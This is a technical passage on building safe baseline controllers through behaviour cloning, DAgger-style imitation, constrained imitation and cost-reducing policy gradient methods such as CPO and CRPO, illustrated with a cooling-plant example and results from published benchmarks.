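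For the cooling plant, the formula is too loose to be useful in practice. In the version with 100 states and five settings, suppose the class contains every deterministic policy that uses the same rule all day. With δ = 0.05, the formula would require about 44,000 days of records, or 120 years, to keep the increase to 0.03. The theorem is a good reason to prefer the log loss, but any justification for relying on a particular imitator would have to come from the test on 99 held-out days.

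### Cloning everything or only the safe episodes

All this assumes a single expert already known to be safe, but recorded data often come from many policies, good and bad. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test for that situation in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their collection, DSRL, contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks. The tasks come from three suites: SafetyGym, where simple robots avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit; BulletGym, which is similar but has shorter episodes; and MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms under a range of cost limits and then removed near-duplicates, so that the episodes varied widely in both reward and cost.

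They cloned these data twice, once from all the episodes and once from only those that met the cost limit. The table gives the average results, first for the representative tasks in the paper's main text and then for every task. Normalised cost is the policy's cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. Normalised reward sets the lowest total reward observed on a task at 0 and the highest at 1.

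| Tasks | Cost, all episodes | Cost, safe episodes | Reward, all episodes | Reward, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 15 selected | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SafetyGym, all 21 | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletGym, 5 selected | 3.35 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| BulletGym, all 8 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive, 3 selected | 2.09 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| MetaDrive, all 9 | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

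Cloning all the recorded data broke the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. A perfect clone of unfiltered data takes each action in each state as often as the recorded policies did, and the environment responds as before. If the state includes the time, the clone's expected cost therefore equals the average cost in the data, so the clone is unsafe whenever that average is above the limit.

Cloning only episodes within the cost limit still produced policies that exceeded it on seven tasks. The paper's appendix describes this method as safe on all tasks, which contradicts the paper's own table. The worst failures are not visible in the averages. On a MetaDrive task with difficult roads and sparse traffic, the clone's cost was 3.25 times the limit, which raises the average for the three selected tasks to 1.20. The average for all nine is only 0.58 because the other eight clones were very cautious.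 On one SafetyGym task, the cost was 3.38 times the limit.

Even a single task's figure is an average over three limits, which in MetaDrive were 10, 20 and 40. A policy with a cost of 16 would score 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 when its cost is divided by each limit. These scores average 0.93, so the policy would count as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 60%. An operator with one fixed limit would need the result for that limit.

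Filtering also lowers reward in many tasks, because the episodes with the highest reward are the most dangerous. On a MetaDrive task with easy roads and average traffic, reward fell from 0.43 to 0.04. But sometimes filtering improved safety with almost no loss of reward. For a simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit, it cut the cost from 3.88 to 0.04 and left the reward at 0.79.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly support these findings, but some seem to reuse earlier results, so they are not fully independent evidence. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, report the same averages for both kinds of cloning as the 2023 paper, so these are probably the same results. They too conclude that cloning safe episodes is safe on average but conservative, and that it fails on several tasks. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025),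 in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report the same figures and say that they took some of their results from DSRL.

New runs provide better evidence. *DexDICE* (2026) uses a revised version of the 38 tasks and finds that plain behaviour cloning still frequently violates the constraints. On nine tasks, Su and colleagues trained their own method, a more elaborate form of cloning, with and without the safety filter. Removing the filter markedly raised the cost and made the results vary more between runs, though it sometimes improved the reward slightly.

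Their main results also suggest that filtering does not cause most of the lost reward. Their imitator learns from episodes chosen by the same rule, but also takes a target reward and the remaining cost budget as inputs. In MetaDrive it earned an average reward of 0.72 at a cost of 0.62, compared with 0.18 at a cost of 0.58 for plain cloning, which copies timid and skilful safe episodes alike. Their imitator still exceeded the cost limit on three tasks, all of which involved driving or walking in a circle. Su and colleagues blame the data, in which high reward went together with high cost and few episodes showed the precise control needed to stay safe.

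Filtering makes the data safer but also leaves less of it, and Liu, Guo and colleagues found that the cost of most algorithms fell as the amount of data grew. A fair test has to separate the effect of safer data from the effect of less data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which reruns both kinds of cloning on 15 of the tasks, does this by also cloning randomly chosen episodes, equal in number to those in the safe set. A plant's operator could make the same comparison with held-out days.

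### Days that ended well by luck

A filter selects episodes by their outcomes, which depend partly on chance. Suppose two operators each ran the cooling plant for 100 days. Each morning, before they knew how the day would turn out, they decided when to start the chillers. The careful operator started them early and had one hot hour every day, a daily cost of about 0.04. The gambler waited, hoping for cloud. On 80 days clouds came and the building did not overheat. On each of the other 20 days it was hot for 18 hours, a cost of 0.75. The gambler's average cost was therefore 0.15, above the threshold of 0.10.

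| Days copied | Average cost of those days | How often the clone gambles | Clone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.096 | 50% | 0.096 |
| Cost at most 0.10 | 0.02 | 44% | 0.09 |
| No hot hours | 0 | 100% | 0.15 |

Filtering at the threshold helps a little, because it removes the gambler's 20 bad days. The stricter filter discards all of the careful operator's days and keeps only the gambler's lucky ones. The remaining data look perfect, but the clone is unsafe because the filter selected for favourable weather as well as behaviour, and the clone can reproduce only the behaviour.

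*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows the same fault in policies that imitate the actions taken in episodes with a chosen total reward. In its example, one action always earns a reward of 1, while two others are gambles. A third of the episodes that earned exactly 1 used a gamble, so a policy that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time, and more data would not correct this.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the quantity that matters. The paper shows that when the two agree, imitating successes is a cautious improvement, and the risk is that it changes too little. In the cooling example, the strict filter raises the chance of a day without hot hours from 40%, for a clone of all the days, to 80%. But the constraint is on expected cost, which also depends on how bad the other days are.

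If the log records which operator was in charge, the plant can average the cost over each operator's complete record, then keep or drop that record as a whole. Here it would keep the careful operator's 100 days and none of the gambler's. This is impossible if the records are anonymous. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) offers an alternative that does not rely on each episode's own result. The method runs a first imitator many times, trains a classifier to predict success from the states the imitator passes through, and keeps the demonstrations whose states have a high average predicted chance of success. The drawback for a safe baseline is that, outside a simulator, somebody has to run an untested imitator and let it fail.

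Filtering can also favour easy conditions. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) points out that when the starting state affects the total reward, selecting demonstrations by reward keeps mostly those with easy starts, and the policy may then fail on hard ones. For a cooling plant, a dataset of only the lowest-cost days would contain many examples of mild weather and few of hot weather. Comparing each day only with days that began in similar conditions would reduce this problem.

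Wrong cost labels can mislead much as luck does, since a faulty sensor can make a dangerous day look safe. Liu, Guo and colleagues simulated such errors by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. Several of the algorithms they tested then earned much less reward and had higher costs.

### PI-SRL: cloning a baseline, then exploring around it

PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) is an early method that covers the whole process, from copying a baseline to improving on it. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a baseline that performs poorly but can demonstrate the task safely. They tested the method in simulations of parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

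García and Fernández's imitator stores cases, each consisting of a state and the action the baseline took there. In a new state, it finds the nearest stored case and repeats that action. At first they stored every case they recorded from the baseline. For the helicopter, 100 episodes produced 600,000 cases, but the imitator still crashed continually. They explain that small differences between its actions and the baseline's added up until the helicopter reached states unlike any in memory, where the nearest case's action was often unsuitable.

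PI-SRL therefore keeps the baseline available while it builds the copy. It treats a state as known if some stored case lies within a set distance, which by default is the average distance between successive states when the baseline runs. The copy acts in known states. Otherwise the baseline acts, and the method stores its action as a new case. In the parking task, with memory limited to 207 cases, the baseline made every decision at first and hardly any after 40 to 50 attempts. The car hit nothing during this stage in either of the two runs the paper shows.

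In its second stage, PI-SRL explores by adding a small random amount to the imitator's action in known states. In unknown states, it again uses the baseline's action. It learns only from episodes whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far, and within those it replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected. Because the simulations include random disturbances, this rule can favor actions that were only lucky, as a filter on recorded days can.

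The size of the random changes determines the risk. García and Fernández start with a tiny value and increase it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes high. They describe PI-SRL as completely safe only if it stops after the first stage, and they think a learner must take some risk to surpass its baseline. Tuning the method this way on a real plant would break the zero-violation requirement, because the operator might discover that the changes were too large only after they had caused harm.

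PI-SRL also requires more of the baseline than a cloned policy alone could provide, because the original controller must stay connected and handle any unfamiliar state that the imitator or exploration leads to. García and Fernández assume only that the controller's actions in those states make disaster less likely, which is weaker than a bound on its expected cost from them.

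## Correcting an imitator that drifts into unsafe states

García and Fernández's helicopter imitator crashed because of compounding error. A small mistake takes the system into states unlike the recorded ones, where the imitator has less to copy and tends to make a larger mistake.

The Hε bound is useful only when the imitator can match the expert's actions exactly. An imitator that sets a valve to several decimal places is slightly off the expert's path from its first decision. Its later behavior depends on whether its errors shrink or grow.

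### Exponential error in a stable system

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that even a stable system may not correct small errors. They assume that the system is stable in a strict sense, with the effect of any disturbance dying away exponentially, both when nobody controls it and when the expert does. They also assume that the expert is deterministic and smooth, where smooth means that its action changes gradually with the state. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions.

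They prove that for any method of producing a smooth, deterministic imitator from demonstrations, there is a system of this kind on which the imitator does badly. Its error on the expert's states can be tiny, but its error when it runs is larger by a factor of at least 1.05^H, apart from a constant and up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the number of decisions in the run. For a day of 24 decisions, 1.05^H is about 3. For a day of 288, it is about 1.3 million, so even a very accurate imitator could reach the ceiling. Cost labels don't help, and neither does random noise in the actions if the noise is the same in every state.

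The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart, much like the two wirings of the chilled-water valve. A version with simple numbers has two quantities, x and y, which should both be zero. If nobody acts, their next values are

system 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y, next y = −0.75x

system 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y, next y = 0.

Both systems settle to zero without any action. In system 1, x would grow by half at every step if y did not counteract that growth. An action adds a chosen amount to each of the next values, and the expert chooses amounts that cancel every term. Every demonstration begins with x at zero, so the demonstrations show only how the expert responds to y. That response is the same in both systems and subtracts 0.75y from the next x.

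The imitator copies this response, which in system 1 removes the influence that was holding x back. It must also respond to x without any data on how to do so. Near zero, a smooth policy's response is roughly proportional to x, so we can treat it as adding ax to the next x, for some constant a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. Over 24 steps, such a multiplier turns an error of 0.001 into at least 0.06. Choosing a = −1.5 would remove the error in one step in system 1, but would more than double it at every step in system 2. Taking no action would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert's response to y.

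In the full construction, the initial error in x comes from another group of states, where the expert follows a curve too intricate to determine exactly from a finite number of demonstrations. The argument also assumes that the learner doesn't know which system it is in, because a learner that knew could limit its choice to imitators that keep that system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several imitators on a simulated system built from the proof. During ordinary behaviour cloning, the imitator's loss on held-out data fell, but its error when run in the system rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every imitator, because they did not depend on x and so left the system's own stability intact.

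### Different policies and wider data

The theorem covers only smooth policies that depend on the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. More complicated policies can avoid its conclusion. One example is a policy that uses action chunking, which means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without observing the state again. During a chunk the imitator can't respond wrongly to its own errors, so a stable system shrinks them. In the simulation, policies that used chunks avoided exponential error. However, chunking also slows reactions. In a plant where the controller makes a decision every five minutes, a chunk of eight actions would mean going 40 minutes between observations.

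Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than ordinary cloning. Their randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate why this might help with a system in which the imitator has learned the size of the correction but not its sign. If it picks the sign at random at each step, it has an even chance of removing the error for good, and otherwise the error more than doubles. After five steps the error survives with probability 1/32, but it is then very large. Such a rare, large error may be acceptable under a limit on expected cost, but not in the vaccine store.

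Better data can make a complicated policy unnecessary. If the recorded states are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, the error of a smooth, deterministic clone grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the two-system example, demonstrations with x away from zero would reveal the right response. Small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording can produce this spread, but they use up some of the margin. The cooling plant's operator would have to show that the controller's expected cost is below the threshold with the disturbances, not just without them.

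All this is harder if the system is unstable without control, like a hovering helicopter. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound in which the error doubles at every step, again up to a ceiling, which means a factor of about 17 million over 24 decisions. The bound applies to every method and every kind of policy, including random ones and ones that remember the past, provided that the system has enough state variables (31 for 24 decisions). Chunking doesn't help, because the errors grow on their own between observations. Widely spread demonstrations still work if the expert stabilises the system. Records that show only the expert's usual path are not enough without further knowledge.

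### Asking the expert during training

An expert that is still available can supply the missing demonstrations. DAgger (dataset aggregation) first trains an imitator on ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the expert and the imitator share control of the system, and the expert gives the action it would take in every state they reach, including states it would never have reached alone. DAgger adds these examples to the data and retrains the imitator, which learns how the expert would recover from the imitator's mistakes.

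The danger lies in letting the imitator act at all. Several variants of DAgger have different rules for this.

| Method | When the imitator acts during data collection |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never |
| DAgger | When a weighted coin toss favours it, which happens more often in each round |
| SafeDAgger | When its action is close enough to the expert's |
| DropoutDAgger | When enough of the actions it might choose are close to the expert's |
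| EnsembleDAgger | When its average action is close to the expert's and its networks agree with one another |

DAgger chooses at random whether the expert or the imitator acts, regardless of danger, so the imitator may be in control when it proposes a disastrous action. SafeDAgger would ideally compare the imitator's action with the expert's at every step. In practice, it trains another network to predict when they will differ, so that it can query the expert less often.

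Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) tested the ideal version and argue that one limit on the difference between the imitator's and expert's actions can't suit every state, because a small deviation may be fatal beside a wall while a large one does no harm in open space. Their method, *EnsembleDAgger*, trains several networks on the same data. The networks tend to agree near recorded states and diverge elsewhere, so the variance of their actions indicates how unfamiliar a state is. If the variance is too high, the expert acts, even if the networks' average action matches the expert's. The method assumes that experts keep their distance from danger, which would make unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous.

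In a test with a simulated pendulum, the variance rule and the difference rule were adjusted so that each let the imitator act in the same share of states. Under the variance rule, these states clustered around the recorded ones, and no run entered a dangerous state. Under the difference rule, they were scattered and included dangerous states where the imitator agreed with the expert by chance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the variance rule produced a better imitator for the same drop in the shared system's score. Using both rules together reduced that score the least. The robot task doesn't define an unsafe state, so the score is only a rough stand-in for safety.

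*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) had earlier measured uncertainty with a single network, by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its action changed. On the same robot, DAgger and SafeDAgger lowered the score of the shared system, but DropoutDAgger did not. Leaving the expert in sole control was just as safe, but the imitator learned poorly because the data covered only the expert's usual path. In a simulation of a car leaving a room, SafeDAgger was also safe, but its imitator was worse than DropoutDAgger's.

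None of these rules guarantees safety, because familiar states can be dangerous. For example, the log may contain many hot afternoons when the cooling plant ran close to capacity. The networks would then agree on what to do on such an afternoon, but a slightly wrong setting could still overheat the building. Menda and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for tasks in which the expert must often pass close to danger.

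These methods also need an expert that can supply an action at every step and take over safely from wherever the imitator leaves the system. The plant's sealed controller meets the first requirement, since it can calculate a setting every hour even when the plant doesn't use it. Its expected cost of 0.04 doesn't show that it meets the second, because that figure is for days when it ran the plant from the start.

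The operator could avoid handovers within a day by assigning each whole day to one controller. Each morning, a random draw would select the imitator with probability 1/16 and the sealed controller otherwise. As in the earlier calculation, the expected cost is at most 0.10 even if the imitator overheats the building all day, provided that the building is back in its usual state by the next morning. From October to May, this would yield about 15 days of states reached by the imitator, each labelled with the action the sealed controller would take. It would also use the entire margin, so the operator would have to be sure that the sealed controller's expected cost is no higher than 0.04.

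### Constraining the imitator's actions

Someone who knows which actions are safe can build that knowledge into the imitator. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, describe such a method. It requires a set of safe actions for each training state, where an action is safe if the system can still stay within its limits indefinitely afterwards. It also requires a way to find the safe action nearest to any proposed one, which is called projection. Training then repeats these steps:

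1. Take one gradient step that brings the network's actions closer to the expert's.
2. Find the network's current action in each training state and project it onto the safe set.
3. Take a gradient step that brings the network's actions closer to the projected ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times before returning to step 1, with the number of repetitions growing slowly, like a logarithm, as training continues.

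A simpler version projects the actions only once per round. It can get stuck because the network uses the same parameters for every state, so it may not be able to match all the projected actions at once. Projecting again after each step gives the network targets closer to the actions it can produce.

A common alternative adds a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. If the expert's own actions are unsafe, any finite penalty produces a compromise between copying them and obeying the constraint. Cao and Borrelli prove that with their method the network's actions instead approach the safe set, as long as the safety steps consistently move them towards it. But the proof covers only the training states, not other states the imitator may drift into.

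They tested the method on a simulated racing car. The expert left the track or turned too far in 31 of 120 episodes. They collected data with DAgger and ran the final imitators without a safety filter.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with a safety filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Clone of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
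| Penalty method, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Interleaved method | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The clone of the filtered expert learned only from safe actions and still failed in one episode out of 15. The interleaved method did much better, but the theory does not explain the improvement because the theorem's conditions did not hold. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the method's safety steps needed correction, and most of the change in the network's actions occurred in states that needed none. Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the data. When they trained plain clones on data collected by an interleaved run, 13 of 360 episodes had a violation, compared with 110 when they used data from a plain run.

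A racing team might accept a 1% violation rate to save 0.08 seconds a lap. But a safe baseline doesn't have to perform well, so the filtered expert is the better choice if the filter can stay in place. Cao and Borrelli themselves recommend a filter as a fallback.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) keeps the safety check in the policy permanently. At every step the policy proposes an action, such as an acceleration. The method counts an action as safe if it can find a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, that would keep the car safe afterwards whatever the other drivers do. It can check only a finite number of actions, so it uses a bound on how much the danger can change between nearby actions to extend each result to the actions around it. If the proposed action is outside the regions shown to be safe, the method substitutes an action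 from the nearest safe region. If it finds no safe region, it carries out the fallback it stored at the previous step.

This guarantees that a car with a safe action at the start stays safe for the whole episode, because it always has a fallback. The guarantee is stricter than a limit on expected cost, but it requires a correct model of the car and a bound on what other drivers can do.

The imitator learns by adversarial training. A second network is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and the imitator adjusts its behaviour to make this harder. Geiger and Straehle show why the safety check should be active during this training. If the check is added only in deployment, it may push the imitator into places it never learned to leave, such as the hard shoulder of a motorway, where it would be safe but stuck. In the worst case, the imitation error then grows with the square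 of the horizon, whereas training with the check keeps the growth linear.

On recorded motorway traffic, imitators trained with the safety check never crashed or left the road, while those without it did so in 11% to 22% of runs. After four seconds, the imitators with the check were 12% to 39% farther from the human driver's recorded position. Adding the check only after training also prevented every crash and gave almost the same accuracy. The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react, and the simulation ignored cars behind the imitator.

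For the cooling plant, the fallback could be to run every chiller at full output. But an engineer who has shown that running them this way is safe from every state the imitator may reach already has a safe baseline, and the imitator only lowers energy use.

### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write the constraint down, but several experts with different aims respect it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that infers a safe set from such experts. It describes each expert by the average totals of chosen features, such as hot hours and chiller starts per day. It assumes that every relevant cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and thresholds. Under this assumption, if two policies are safe, any policy whose totals are a weighted average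 of theirs is also safe.

Suppose one safe operator averages one hot hour and ten chiller starts a day, and another averages two hot hours and four starts. A policy that averages 1.5 hot hours and seven starts is halfway between them, so it is safe under any constraint of the assumed form that both operators meet. CoCoRL doesn't accept a policy with one hot hour and four starts, even though it looks at least as good as either operator on both counts, because the demonstrations don't show that fewer starts are better. Too few starts might mean, for example, that a chiller runs too long without stopping.

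With more experts, the safe set is the convex hull of their totals, the region those totals enclose. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe, and that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. If the totals are estimated from recorded episodes, the guarantee allows a small excess over the threshold, and the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of that excess. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm then searches the set for a policy that suits a new task.

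In simulated driving at a crossroads, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and then drove straight on safely. It also stayed safe when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive, while copies of the demonstrated policies did not. The limits it infers are on the totals, so they still apply when traffic changes, whereas a copied policy produces different totals in different traffic. With few demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy in the safe set, and the car fell back on a default controller that waited before the crossroads. Results became good after about 200 demonstrations.

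CoCoRL therefore starts from policies already known to be safe, so it is more useful for adapting a baseline to a new task or new conditions than for finding the first one. Its guarantee also fails if the features leave out something that affects safety. For example, if harm depends on humidity and no feature records it, a policy inside the hull may be unsafe.

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which needs safe demonstrations, the task's reward and live interaction with the system, but does not try to identify the constraint. A network estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. In unlikely states, the method imposes a penalty and discourages the learner from valuing any action above a comparable demonstrated one, so the learner has less reason to explore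 there in search of reward. Their earlier method, in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), uses an adjustable penalty to keep the learner close to the expert, which enforces the constraints only softly.

SafeQIL has no safety guarantee, and on four simulated robot tasks it was less safe than the human demonstrators it learned from. Its average safety cost was 30% to 92% lower than that of a learner that ignored safety, but still ranged from 29 to 70, while the demonstrators' cost was zero on every task. On the task with the highest average, the standard deviation between training runs was 73. SafeQIL's learner also has to visit unfamiliar states to be penalised for them, so training outside a simulator could cause the harm that a safe baseline is supposed to prevent.

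### Signs that an imitator is drifting

A low loss on the expert's data does not rule out drift, as the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues showed. A trial like the one in the hotel does not rule it out either, because the old loops drove the valves and the system only logged the learner's proposals. The old loops determined which states the system reached, so the learner's errors could not build up. Drift appears only when the imitator acts, which is a reason to begin with short runs and an expert ready to take over.

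The simplest sign of drift is the share of decisions that the expert or a safety filter takes over. If it rises during the day, the imitator is probably moving away from the states it knows. A fall between training rounds is encouraging only if the takeover rule has stayed the same. Takeovers also hide the cost the imitator would incur alone, just as the operator's help on summer days hid the old controller's. Because a good record reflects the imitator and expert together, the imitator needs a separate test without takeovers.

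Distance from the recorded states can give an earlier warning. The operator can measure it directly, as PI-SRL does, or estimate it from the disagreement among several networks. Direct measurement is a useful check on the estimate, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The expert also meets unfamiliar weather, so the operator should set the normal range using held-out days when the expert was in control.

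How quickly the indoor temperature moves away from past records helps to distinguish drift from an unusual day. Suppose it differs from the nearest comparable record by 0.2 °C at 9 a.m., 0.3 °C at 10 and 0.45 °C at 11. The gap is growing by half every hour and at that rate would pass 2 °C by 3 p.m. An alarm at 11 a.m. would let the old controller take over while the building is still close to the conditions in that controller's records. A gap that jumps to 0.5 °C when a warm front arrives and then stays there is more likely to be caused by the weather.

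## Lowering a policy's cost by policy gradient

If the best available candidate is still too costly, its operator can try to lower its expected cost by training it. Huang and colleagues name policy gradient algorithms, alongside imitation, as a practical way to bring expected cost below the threshold. The operator sets the reward aside, estimates how expected cost changes with each of the policy's parameters, moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats until a pessimistic estimate of the cost is at or below τ − κ, where κ is the margin the learner will need. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes experiments whose safe initial policies were trained this way, on the safety objective alone. It adds that in practice a simple hand-designed controller can also serve as the safe initial policy, though it usually performs poorly.

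### The gradient of expected cost

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let ξ stand for a whole episode, with all its states and actions. If P_θ(ξ) is the probability of the episode under the policy and C(ξ) is its total cost, then the expected cost is a sum over all possible episodes:

V_c(θ) = Σ P_θ(ξ) C(ξ).

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of V_c, one for each parameter. Changing θ changes how likely each episode is but not what it costs, so only P_θ(ξ) has to be differentiated. Since ∇P equals P times ∇log P,

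∇V_c(θ) = Σ P_θ(ξ) C(ξ) ∇log P_θ(ξ).

This is an average over the policy's own episodes, so the operator can estimate it by running the policy.

The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the probabilities the policy gives to its actions, and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The rest vanish, as the derivation in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) shows, which leaves

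∇V_c(θ) = E[ C(ξ) × Σ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions in the episode. The operator therefore needs no model of how the building responds to a setting. The term ∇log π_θ(a | s), called the score, is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. A step against the gradient makes the actions of expensive episodes less likely.

This version weights every decision by the whole day's cost, including the cost of hot hours that came before it. A more precise version replaces C(ξ) with the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is the expected future cost if the policy takes action a in state s, minus the expected future cost if it chooses its action as usual. Both versions give the same gradient on average, but the second version's estimates usually vary less.

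For a softmax policy, which has one parameter for each state and action and makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter, the slope has a simple form. Apart from a discount on later costs, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives it as

d(s) × π(a | s) × A_c(s, a),

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in an episode. The slope is close to zero if the policy rarely visits the state or rarely takes the action, even when the action matters a great deal.

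### Two settings and one parameter

Suppose the cooling plant's policy chooses each morning between a high chiller setting, with an average cost of 0.02, and a low one, with an average cost of 0.30. The low setting saves energy. The policy chooses it with probability p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where θ is the only parameter. The expected cost is 0.02 + 0.28p, and its slope with respect to θ is 0.28p(1 − p). The general formula gives the same result, with one visit, probability p and a cost advantage of 0.28(1 − p).

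The search starts at θ = 0, where the odds are even and the cost is 0.16. The slope there is 0.07, so with a step size of 5 the first step lowers θ by 0.35.

| Steps taken | θ | Probability of the low setting | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.413 | 0.136 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.334 | 0.114 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.269 | 0.095 |
| 4 | −1.28 | 0.218 | 0.081 |
| 5 | −1.51 | 0.180 | 0.070 |
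| 6 | −1.72 | 0.152 | 0.062 |

Three steps bring the cost below the threshold of 0.10. A margin of 0.03 requires a cost of at most 0.07. The fifth policy's cost is slightly too high, at 0.0705, but the sixth policy meets the requirement.

The table uses exact slopes, but a real search has to estimate them from individual days. At even odds, the score is 0.5 for the low setting and −0.5 for the high one. A day on the low setting contributes 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and a day on the high setting contributes 0.02 × (−0.5) = −0.01. These average to the correct slope of 0.07, but a single day gives either about twice that or the wrong sign. If the operator first subtracts the policy's average cost of 0.16, both kinds of day contribute exactly 0.07. Some noise remains in practice because real days vary in cost even at the same setting, but subtracting the average reduces it, which is why practical methods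 work with advantages.

### The recovery step

A step size of 5 happens to suit this example. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, a step that is harmless in one direction may change the policy completely in another. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, address this problem with an algorithm known as CPO. It normally raises reward while keeping the estimated cost within its limit. When no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, it ignores reward and takes a recovery step:

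θ_new = θ_k − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

Here θ_k is the current parameter vector and b is the gradient of expected cost. The matrix H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as the parameters move. Behaviour is compared using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are), averaged over the states the current policy visits. δ caps this divergence, and the policies within the cap form the trust region. The cap is needed because the cost estimates come from the current policy's episodes and are unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently.

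To a first approximation, the formula gives the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows. Multiplying b by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions that hardly affect behaviour and shortens it in directions that affect behaviour strongly. The square root then scales the step to reach the edge of the region. Because the formula relies on approximations, Achiam and colleagues follow it with a backtracking line search, which tries the full step and shortens it until estimates from the sampled episodes pass the algorithm's checks.

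For the two chiller settings, H is p(1 − p) and the step in θ is √(2δ / (p(1 − p))). With δ = 0.01, successive steps lower the cost from 0.160 to 0.140, 0.121, 0.103, 0.086, 0.071 and 0.057. The steps in θ grow slightly as the policy becomes more deterministic, whereas ordinary gradient steps shrink. The difference of 0.28 between the two settings cancels out, so the step would be just as long if they differed by 0.001. So when the estimate of b is mostly noise, the recovery step still moves the full distance in a more or less random direction, unless the line search stops it.

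*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) mixes the cost gradient with the reward gradient during recovery. A weight t of 1 gives CPO's step. Smaller weights also push reward down, because the paper reasons that less reward means less violation in its tasks. Weights of 0.75 and 1 worked best, which gives little support for mixing. The reasoning would hold for the cooling plant, where wasting energy keeps the building cool, but not for a system in which poor performance is itself dangerous.

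### When to lower cost and when to seek reward

An operator who only wants a baseline can stop once the cost is low enough. Training further for reward would make the policy more useful, but it can also use up the margin. CPO resumes maximizing reward as soon as it can meet the limit. From the policy with cost 0.103 above, it would lower the cost only to about 0.10, since going further would waste energy. The simplest remedy is to set the algorithm's limit to τ − κ instead of τ.

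*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses a simpler rule. Before each update, the algorithm estimates every cost. If each cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance η, the algorithm takes one step to raise reward. Otherwise it picks any cost above that threshold and takes one step to lower it. The starting policy doesn't have to be safe. At the end, the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from those that passed the check.

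Penalty methods, such as OptPess-PrimalDual, react more slowly, because the weight on cost takes time to rise after a violation and to fall afterwards. In simulations of balancing a pole and swinging a two-link arm, CRPO brought the costs below their limits much faster than a penalty method, then held them almost exactly at the limits. Xu and colleagues count this as a success, since it earns the most reward, but such a policy has no margin. The tolerance is also a drawback for a baseline, because it allows costs up to η above the limit. With a target of 0.07 and η = 0.01, the operator would have to set CRPO's limit at 0.06.

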